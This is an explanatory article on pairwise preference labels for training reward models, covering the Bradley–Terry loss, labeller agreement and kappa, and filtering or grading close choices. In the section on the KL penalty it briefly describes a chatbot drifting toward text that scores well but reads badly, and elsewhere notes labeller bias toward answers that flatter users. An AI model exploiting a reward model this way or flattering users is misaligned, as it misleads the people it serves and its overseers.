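# Pairwise preference labels for reward models: clear choices and choices between wordings

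## How a choice between two answers trains a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good people would find the answer. Chatbot developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many of these choices, train the reward model to predict them, and use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose between the answers are labellers, whom papers also call annotators, raters or crowdworkers. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better.

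Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no usable reward formula. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the standard way of training chat models to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

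Some of these choices are much easier than others, as two constructed examples show. In the first, the threat pair, a user wants a text message that will frighten a former partner into replying. One answer is the requested message. The other is a refusal with an offer to help with a calmer message or with what to do if no reply comes. In the second, the egg pair, a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer reads: "Lower the egg into boiling water. Seven minutes gives a soft yolk, ten a firm one. Cool it in cold water." The other reads: "For a soft yolk, boil the egg for seven minutes, and for a firm yolk, ten. Have the water boiling first, and put the egg in cold water afterwards."

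The answers in the threat pair differ in stance, which is whether an answer helps with an ethically loaded request, helps in part, or declines. The egg pair is a wording-only pair, since its answers have the same content and stance but different phrasing. A clear choice is a pair in which nearly all labellers would pick the same answer, and would pick it again a week later. In a close choice, labellers see little difference between the answers or disagree about which is better. Either kind of pair can be a clear or a close choice. Labellers may disagree about whether to help with a doubtful request, and they may consistently reject a wording that rambles for a page.

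### One label from start to finish

Developers start with a language model they have already trained on example answers to respond to questions. They give it the egg prompt twice. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it produces two different answers. A labeller reads both and chooses one. Some forms also let the labeller mark a tie or note how much better the chosen answer is, but the standard method keeps only which answer the labeller chose.

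Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If both egg answers gave twenty minutes for a soft yolk, the labeller would still have to choose one, and the training data would record it as the preferred answer.

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a copy of the language model and add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. Training adjusts the network to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. Most teams go through the data only once, since a second pass tends to make the network memorise individual pairs.

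Then the scores go to work. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without a penalty of this kind, the model can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model only approximates what people like. A team can also use the scores to select: it samples many answers and either trains on the best-scoring ones or simply shows the user the top one. Direct preference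 optimisation uses the same preference pairs but adjusts the language model on them directly, with no separate reward model.

Labellers never see most of these later answers. The choice about the egg matters almost entirely because it affects the scores of other answers, to other prompts, which nobody has compared. So a bad label on an unimportant pair can still make those scores worse if the network generalizes from it.

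### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that people will prefer $y_1$, and a large positive gap means they are almost certain to prefer it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

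Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction was bad. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose 95% of people prefer the refusal in the threat pair and 55% prefer the first wording in the egg pair. Given many labels on one pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance that a person prefers the favoured answer equals the share $p$ of people who do. This happens at a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94, for the threat pair and $\ln\frac{55}{45}$, or about 0.20, for the egg pair. Two labellers drawn at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a majority of three prefers the favoured answer with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$.

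| | Threat pair | Egg pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring the favoured answer | 95% | 55% |
| Fitted reward gap | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Chance that two labellers agree | about 90% | about 50% |
| Chance that a majority of three picks the favoured answer | about 99% | about 57% |

On the egg pair, two labellers agree about half the time, as they would by chance. Tripling the number of labellers barely helps, and a majority vote would need roughly 270 of them to have a 95% chance of picking the favoured wording.

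The loss shows the same contrast. With a gap of zero, a reward model has an average loss of 0.693 on either pair. Fitting the threat pair perfectly lowers that to about 0.199, while fitting the egg pair perfectly lowers it only to 0.688. Close choices are not necessarily harmless, even though a reward model has so little to learn from them.

That conclusion may not hold for real datasets. When the gap is zero, a single label changes the scores with the same force whichever pair it belongs to, because the slope of the loss there is one half in both cases. The egg pair ends up with a small gap only because, of every hundred labels, 45 favour one answer and cancel 45 of the 55 that favour the other. Real datasets do not have a hundred labels per pair. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about whether AI agents leak private information, has between two and six per prompt in its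 training portion, with an average of about 2.5. Any cancelling must therefore happen across different pairs that the network treats as similar, and whether it does has to be tested.

The figure of 2.94 also depends partly on the formula. Under Bradley–Terry, the predicted rate of mistakes falls towards zero as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. With that correction, the formula cannot predict more than 95% of choices for one answer, however large the gap. Reward gaps on very clear choices are imprecise because they depend heavily on this assumption. The threat pair's fitted gap would have no finite value under the correction, while the egg pair's would only move from 0.20 to 0.22.

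Bradley–Terry also makes a more basic assumption, that a single scale of scores can fit people's preferences. If 95% of people prefer answer A to B and 55% prefer B to C, the reward model must predict that about 96% prefer A to C, whether or not they do. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that minimising the loss in such cases gives the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true shares, with the most weight on the comparisons that appear most often in the data. Training therefore produces scores even when no single scale fits people's choices. They also found that scores with larger gaps between answers are easier to learn from a given amount of data, so close choices are again harder to learn.

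### Agreement, consistency and being right

The most common measure of how far a team should trust its labels is the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same answer in the same pair. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so an agreement rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance.

Guessing can also give more than 50%. Imagine two labellers who barely read and who each click the left-hand answer nine times in ten. They will agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

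$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each option. The two left-clickers have an expected rate of 82% as well, so their kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Over a set of pairs all like the threat pair, with the favoured answer on the left half the time, kappa would be about 0.81. Over a set like the egg pair it would be about 0.01.

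Test-retest consistency is how often one person repeats the same choice when shown the same pair again. It can distinguish two possible causes of a 55% split. Labellers may not care about the wording, so that each picks the first version with a 55% chance every time. This is label noise, meaning random error in the labels. Or there may be a real difference of taste, with 55% of people firmly preferring the first version and 45% firmly preferring the second. In both cases, two people agree about 50% of the time, the reward model fits the same gap of 0.20, and everything else in the table is the same. But a person repeats their choice only about half the time in the first case, and always in the second. Telling the two apart requires asking the same person twice, so a dataset with one label per person per pair can't show which one caused the split.

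None of these measures shows that a label is right, because people can agree on a mistake. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data. Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, certain formatting, good openings, and answers that flatter the user or agree with what the user already believes. If a prompt contains a false belief and nine in ten labellers prefer the answer that agrees with it, the agreement rate is 82% and kappa is 0.64, the same as if nine in ten had preferred the answer that corrects it. The same labellers might also repeat their mistaken choices a month later.

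Labellers usually work from long written instructions, covering priorities and corner cases, that the buyer and supplier of the data have agreed on. If the instructions are to prefer refusals of threatening messages, high agreement on the threat pair partly measures how well labellers follow instructions. The buyer may want exactly that, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence of what people think.

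### What human labels still do in 2026

Human choices were once the main signal in this kind of training, but teams now also use cheaper ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For more open tasks, teams write rubrics. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defines them, rubrics break quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. Language models also act as labellers, choosing between answers.

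Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. At a dollar each, the 270 labels needed to settle the egg pair would cost $270, far too much for one pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The same book lists human biases, so "little bias" can only mean less than AI labels have.

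Developers still use human pairs, though. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. Google (2026) includes human-preference data in its summary of what it trains Gemini on. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses synthetic safety data and two collections of human choices, one of them from a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. Its reward model is a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring and ranking them. In the company's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each training sample goes either to an automatic checker or to a reward model, depending on the task.

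Rubrics can also depend on human choices between two answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics that people had written in advance did little better than chance at predicting which of two research reports people preferred. Rubrics written for each question by models trained on human choices predicted the preferred report about 65% of the time.

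Nobody outside the companies that train the leading models knows what balance of human and AI labels they use. Lambert describes research in which the best mix came from sending the difficult items to people and most of the rest to AI. If companies do the same, the pairs that human labellers see probably include more close choices than they did in 2022.

### Four views of a close choice

Researchers disagree about how much a label on a close choice, such as the egg pair, is worth. Some think these labels are mostly noise and that teams should leave them out of training. Others would keep them, because even a slight preference is informative if training accounts for how slight it is. A third view is that labellers split because people want different things, which a single score cannot represent. A fourth is that many of these labels don't reflect preferences at all, because the labeller had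 no view until asked.

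## How labellers decide, and how often they agree

The value of a label on a close choice depends on how the labeller decided. Four projects between 2020 and 2023 described in some detail what they told and showed their labellers, and the labelling tasks differed a good deal.

### What four projects asked of labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Before seeing the post, a labeller read the summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. The labeller then compared the summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better.

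The instructions listed six criteria in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Style covered only whether the summary matched the style of the original post. Readability came under clarity, the second criterion, so a labeller who followed the list would still have given weight to wording. New labellers practised on a shared set of pairs, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

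In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors score and then rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers encouraged ties between answers that were about equally good. Ranking produces pairs quickly, since nine answers without ties give 36 pairs. But eight of those pairs are neighbours in the ranking, and many of these will be close choices that nobody set out to collect.

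When the contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. On the threat pair, labellers who followed these rules would agree with one another at each stage, choosing the frightening message in training and the refusal in evaluation.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers chose the more helpful and honest answer in the helpfulness task, and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for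 the quality of their writing, without checking how often their choices agreed with anyone else's.

A longer set of instructions asked workers on the helpfulness task to check facts and warned them about invented websites and statistics. The researchers did not expect workers to check much, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

For its 2023 Llama 2 chat models, Meta had labellers write a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and choose one, with no option to call a tie. Labellers also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and collected more than a million comparisons.

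The egg pair would look different in each dataset. A labeller might give it a confidence near the middle of OpenAI's nine-point scale, or a tie in the InstructGPT ranking. At Anthropic the worker would press a button near the middle, and the researchers would drop the comparison if that button marked the weakest preference available. At Meta the labeller would pick a winner and mark it "negligibly better / unsure". Two projects could therefore report different agreement rates even if the same people compared the same answers.

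### Agreement by difficulty

Stiennon and colleagues found the clearest evidence that agreement depends on the pair. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same fully trained model. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, in which one summary came from an earlier model and the other from the person who wrote the post. When they had discussed the pairs with each other, they agreed on about 95%.

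| Project and pairs | Who chose | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, hardest pairs | Two researchers | about 65% |
| Same project, easiest pairs | Two researchers | about 80% |
| Same project, after discussion | Two researchers | about 95% |
| Same project, training data | Two labellers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labellers | 72.6% |
| Same project | Two labellers who supplied no training data | 77.3% |
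| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% |

These agreement rates are not directly comparable. When the summarisation project compared its labellers with the researchers, it left out pairs on which either person expressed indifference. If it did the same when comparing researchers with each other, 65% overstates how often they would agree across all the hardest pairs. The 95% is also hard to interpret. Discussion may have helped the researchers notice errors they had missed, or it may have led them to settle on a common rule for cases that could have gone either way. Both would raise agreement, but only the first would mean that the pairs had a better answer all along.

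Anthropic's 63% agreement figure comes from about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The figure also compares researchers with workers who had not been trained to agree with them. OpenAI did train its labellers to agree with researchers in the summarisation project. On one subset of pairs, those labellers matched researchers 77% of the time and researchers matched each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

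In the InstructGPT study, screened labellers agreed with one another less often than unscreened ones, by almost five percentage points. The screened group, who labelled the training data, had passed a test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Anthropic ran into a related problem when it asked crowdworkers to review one another's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the answers were harder to tell apart. An agreement rate depends as much on the pairs as on the labellers, so a company that used it to decide whom to keep could lose the labellers who ask the hardest questions.

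### Why labels limit accuracy on close choices

Meta reported that its labellers agreed more often on pairs with more distinct answers, but it did not give agreement rates for each preference strength. It published how often its reward models picked the same answer as the labeller. It trained one model mainly for helpfulness and one mainly for safety, and tested each on both helpfulness and safety data.

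| Reward model | Test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

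A reward model with an accuracy of 54.7% may be doing little better than guessing, or it may be close to the best that any model can do. A reward model makes the same prediction about a pair whoever labels it. It is most accurate when it predicts the answer that most people prefer, but it then misses every label from the minority. A perfect reward model would therefore match a single label 55% of the time on the egg pair and 95% on the threat pair.

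The agreement rate gives a range for this ceiling. If two randomly chosen labellers agree on a fraction $a$ of pairs, and their labels are independent, the highest possible accuracy $c$ satisfies

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For a given rate of agreement between labellers, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and highest when people split in the same proportion on every pair. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. Its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The 72.4% could therefore be almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it.

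Labellers in the summarisation data agreed 72% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72% and 83%. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced single labels with the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A majority vote is a prediction of what the next person will choose, so the ceiling on those pairs is probably at least 77%. On many of the pairs, most people must have shared a preference that a single label often missed, because voting would not have helped if people had been either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

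The best evidence that the labels are the problem for Meta's closest pairs comes from comparing its helpfulness and safety reward models. On helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model scores 16 points higher than the safety model. On pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure", it scores only 2.5 points higher. If a good model could predict the preferences behind these close labels, training on helpfulness data should have helped more. Both models may still have failed to detect something subtle that people saw. Without agreement rates for each preference strength, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

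The ceiling also applies only to measured accuracy. A reward model that learns from many noisy labels can average out some of the noise, and may end up closer to the common view than a typical labeller. For example, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

The safety rows in Meta's table are limited evidence that ethical choices are easier to predict, because only 18% of the safety data paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. The safety model was right on 94.3% of those pairs. Its accuracy was 56.9% when both answers were safe (47% of the data) and 59.9% when both were unsafe (35%). Meta had also removed every pair in which a labeller chose the unsafe answer over the safe one, so the 94.3% comes from data without any such disagreements.

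As Meta's chat models improved, its labellers were increasingly choosing between two good answers. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. A later batch could therefore show lower agreement than an earlier one even if the labellers had become more skilled.

### Does "much better" mean a more reliable label?

Meta's figures show that its reward models predicted strong preferences more accurately than weak ones, but they don't directly show whether people are more consistent when they say "much better". Two papers from 2026 tested this, one by asking the same people again and the other by comparing different people's answers.

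*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. In each pair, only one answer used their personal details. Participants could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%).

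The difference is 15 points, but the sample is very small. If each choice is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from about 7 points in the opposite direction to 37 points in the expected one. The pairs were probably also easier than usual, because the researchers screened 100 candidates per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences relating to memory. Even so, people did not repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices, though some of these may have changed only to "about the same".

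The other test found a much smaller effect. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which several labellers judge each pair on a scale from slightly to much better. They set aside one labeller's vote and kept only the cases where the others all preferred the same answer. The labeller whose vote was set aside agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their preference was slight on average, and every time when it was strong. With more than 7,000 votes, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

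The gap is small partly because agreement that starts at 96% can rise by at most four points. It starts that high because the test leaves out cases where the other labellers disagreed among themselves. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't mean that labellers always agreed in HelpSteer3.

The way NVIDIA cleans its data probably matters as well. For an earlier dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five labellers rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three most similar votes and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the three votes are 2, 2 and −1, they span three points and the pair is dropped. When the three votes favour different answers, the pair is therefore kept only if all three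 labellers said "slightly better" (1 or −1).

If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, the filter alone would guarantee the 100% agreement on stronger preferences. The audit's counts are consistent with this. It drew 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs and found about 118 disagreements. A vote is usable only when the other labellers agree with each other, so a unanimous pair with three votes supplies three usable votes, while a pair with one dissenter supplies only the dissenter's. If 118 of the pairs have one dissenter and the rest are unanimous, the total is exactly 7,165.

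So the 3.65 points are probably a poor guide to how informative strength is in uncleaned labels. The retest is more relevant, because it kept people's repeated choices even when they clashed, but it is too small to establish the size of the effect. It also measured how consistently each person chose rather than how often different people agreed.

People may not mean the same thing by "slightly". Stiennon and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each labeller on the nine-point scale, above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time on average. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together, using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement was only moderate before cleaning, at 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they removed the votes that disagreed most, by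 keeping the three most similar votes for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread votes.

### Ratings, choices and reasons

Instead of asking labellers to choose between two answers, a team could have them rate each answer separately and then compare the ratings. The labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference did both, so its data can be used to check whether the two methods give the same result. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities, and then chose between the two answers.

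Helpfulness ratings and choices mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the direction and strength of the choice. Conflicts were concentrated in pairs with equal ratings, where labellers still preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of cases. In 7.4% of all samples, the ratings differed by at least a point but there was no overall preference, probably because labellers disagreed and their choices averaged out.

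Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as evidence that direct choices pick up differences too small to show on a five-point scale. This is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a three while one is slightly better. But labellers could not mark two valid answers as equally good, so some of the apparent preferences may have been guesses.

Suppose three labellers see no difference and each picks one of the two "slightly better" options at random. All three will match a quarter of the time, and the pair will then show an overall preference. If four labellers guess and the researchers keep the three most similar votes, the chance that those three match rises to 62.5%. With five labellers, a match is certain, because at least three of the five votes must be the same. How much of the 45.5% reflects real preferences therefore depends on how many of these pairs had more than three labellers.

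Position may also have mattered more when the choice was close. Labellers in HelpSteer2-Preference slightly preferred the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Stronger preferences were split almost evenly, at about 23% for the second answer and 22% for the first. The second answer may have come from a better model more often, since it also received higher helpfulness ratings overall. Or labellers may have tended to favour the answer they read last, especially when the two answers differed little.

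The labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference also had to write why they preferred an answer. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write such a reason and then name the better answer. This model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with an agreed better answer. A similar model that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 91.5%. The written reasons may have left out part of what decided the choice, or the model may have been bad at learning from them.

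Researchers can also compare choices with measurable features of the answers, without asking labellers for their reasons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this for 291 pairs in which participants, judging answers to their own questions, had called one answer much better. The strongest predictors of whether the personalised answer won were whether it had more headings than the other answer and whether it was longer. Both predicted this better than the relevance of the remembered details to the question, which the study had set out to measure. A longer answer may also contain more useful advice, so this doesn't prove that participants were choosing on appearance.

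## Leaving close choices out, or keeping them with their strength

One way to deal with unreliable labels on close choices is to leave them out of training. Another is to keep them and record how close each choice was. Both approaches assume that the quality of every answer lies on one scale, and that a labeller judges the difference between two answers with some error. That error rarely changes the label on the threat pair, where the difference is large, but often decides it on the egg pair, where the difference is very small.

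### The case for training on clear choices

By one measure, a reward model learns far more from a label on a clear choice than from one on a close choice. Moving from a gap of zero to the right gap lowers the average loss by about 0.49 on the threat pair and 0.005 on the egg pair, so the model learns about as much from one label on the threat pair as from a hundred on the egg pair.

Meta made a related argument for Llama 2, that a reward model's accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible, because training can make the chatbot much worse if the reward model scores a dangerous answer above a safe one, while a user still gets a good answer if it misranks two good answers about eggs. The argument is weaker if the reward model makes the same small mistake on thousands of close pairs, since the effect can add up during training.

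The hundredfold figure also depends on what a team wants to learn. If it wants to estimate the size of the gap, the information in one label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the favoured answer. This is 0.248 for the egg pair and 0.048 for the threat pair. With 100 labels on each, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.20 for the egg pair and 0.46 for the threat pair.

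Labels on a close choice measure the gap between two answers more precisely than labels on a clear choice, but they still leave it unclear which answer people prefer. An estimated gap of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 could easily have the wrong sign, while one of 2.94 with a standard error of 0.46 could not. Clear choices are therefore better for learning which answer is better, though close ones are more useful for learning that two answers are nearly equal.

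### How teams discard close choices

For Anthropic's 2022 data, Bai and colleagues dropped only the comparisons that workers had rated at the weakest available strength. They weighted the rest equally, so a choice one step above the weakest counted as much as the strongest.

Meta discarded more for Llama 3. Its labellers could rate the chosen answer significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company used only pairs with the top two ratings, both for the reward model and for direct preference optimisation. Meta also removed the margin term from the Llama 2 loss, which had encouraged larger score gaps for stronger preferences, because it helped less as the amount of data grew. The strength ratings therefore only determined which pairs were used for training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with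 Ordinal Feedback*, object that this wastes labels that people spent time on and loses the difference between "significantly better" and "better".

After picking an answer, Llama 3's labellers could also edit it or tell the model how to improve it. For some prompts, this gave three answers ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. An edit can give a clear preference even if the two original answers were about equally good.

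As models improve, more of the pairs are close, as Meta found with Llama 2, so a team that discards close choices pays for more labels it never uses. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved, which may have kept the answers further apart.

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA discarded labels because labellers disagreed, regardless of the strength they had given. At least three people rated each answer on five-point scales, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, and the company supplying the labels removed labellers who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, the researchers and the supplier excluded about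 half of all annotations.

Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last step. Some of the first rise may come from better labelling, because the team had also clarified its guidelines, for example on rating helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues added a step to their three-vote filter. They averaged the three remaining votes, rounded the average to a whole number, and removed the 22% of pairs where it was zero. If two labellers call the first answer slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair is removed. Removing these pairs left 7,118 and raised kappa from 0.843 to 0.878.

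### Agreement after filtering

The 0.878 describes only the votes kept after filtering. If five people labelled every pair by flipping a coin, keeping the three most similar votes would raise kappa from 0 to 1, even though nobody had read the answers. NVIDIA's labellers agreed much more often than chance would predict before any filtering, but the rise from 0.489 to 0.878 doesn't show how much of the removed disagreement was error.

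Suppose three labellers compare the egg pair. Each has a 55% chance of preferring the first wording, and all of them call their choice slightly better. They will be unanimous about 26% of the time, and in those cases they will choose the first wording about 65% of the time. When they split two to one, the HelpSteer2-Preference rule drops the pair.

The filter would therefore remove about three quarters of pairs like this one. In about a third of the remaining pairs, all three labellers would have chosen the less popular wording. In the filtered data, the remaining pairs look the same as pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. The filter still helps, since it leaves the popular wording as the winner about two thirds of the time, compared with 57% for a simple majority of three. It also keeps most of the clear pairs. With a 95% preference, three labellers are unanimous about 86% of the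 time, and almost always for the favoured answer.

Filtering can also remove the best-informed vote. If one labeller checks a fact and finds an error that two others missed, the filter drops that labeller's vote as an outlier and keeps the other two. An outlier may also just have different taste. HelpSteer2 allowed a two-point difference partly because ratings can differ for subjective reasons.

Supporters of filtering can reply that a team doesn't need every pair, and that it may get a better reward model from 7,000 labels it trusts than from 10,000 it doesn't. Experiments can test this. NVIDIA also published its agreement figures from before and after filtering, so readers can see how much filtering changed agreement, which they couldn't tell from the final figure alone.

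But even a perfect filter removes useful data. If a team drops every pair on which labellers split, the reward model gets no examples of answers that should have nearly equal scores. It may then score the two egg answers very differently because of a feature, such as length, that happened to separate good answers from bad ones in the clear pairs.

### Equal labels and grades

The simplest way to keep a close choice is to let the labeller call it equal. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Their contractors could choose one of two clips, mark them as equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward gap, the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, the loss is

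$$\mathcal{L} = -z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first option, 0 if they chose the second, and one half if they chose "equal". For an "equal" label, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. The researchers left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

Equal labels can be too common. In some tests, a program replaced the contractors and compared clips by the true game score. In many pairs of Atari clips, both clips scored zero, so the program labeled them equal. Christiano and colleagues found these ties informative as long as there weren't too many. If every label were a tie, a reward model could fit the data perfectly by giving every clip the same score.

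The same loss works for any value of $z$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the label on the egg pair is 0.7 in favour of the first wording. The loss is then lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}$, or about 0.85, and rises if the gap grows further. With a hard label, where $z$ equals 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. In practice, training for only one pass limits the gap, as do opposing labels on similar pairs.

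Liu and colleagues propose representing preference strength with grades on a five-point scale, where "better" could be 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. A "slightly better" label would train the reward model towards a reward gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Their simulations used 0.8 instead of 0.75, which raises the gap to about 1.39, so the gap depends heavily on a number the team chooses.

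To give the number a meaning, they suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. Their method then assumes only that labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first answer, 60% of labellers might say "better" and 40% "same", which averages 0.8. They compare this to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

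Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues proved that graded labels and hard labels give the same expected loss. With unlimited data, both would lead to the same reward model. But graded labels vary less by chance, so a model trained on a limited dataset is less able to fit random patterns in the labels.

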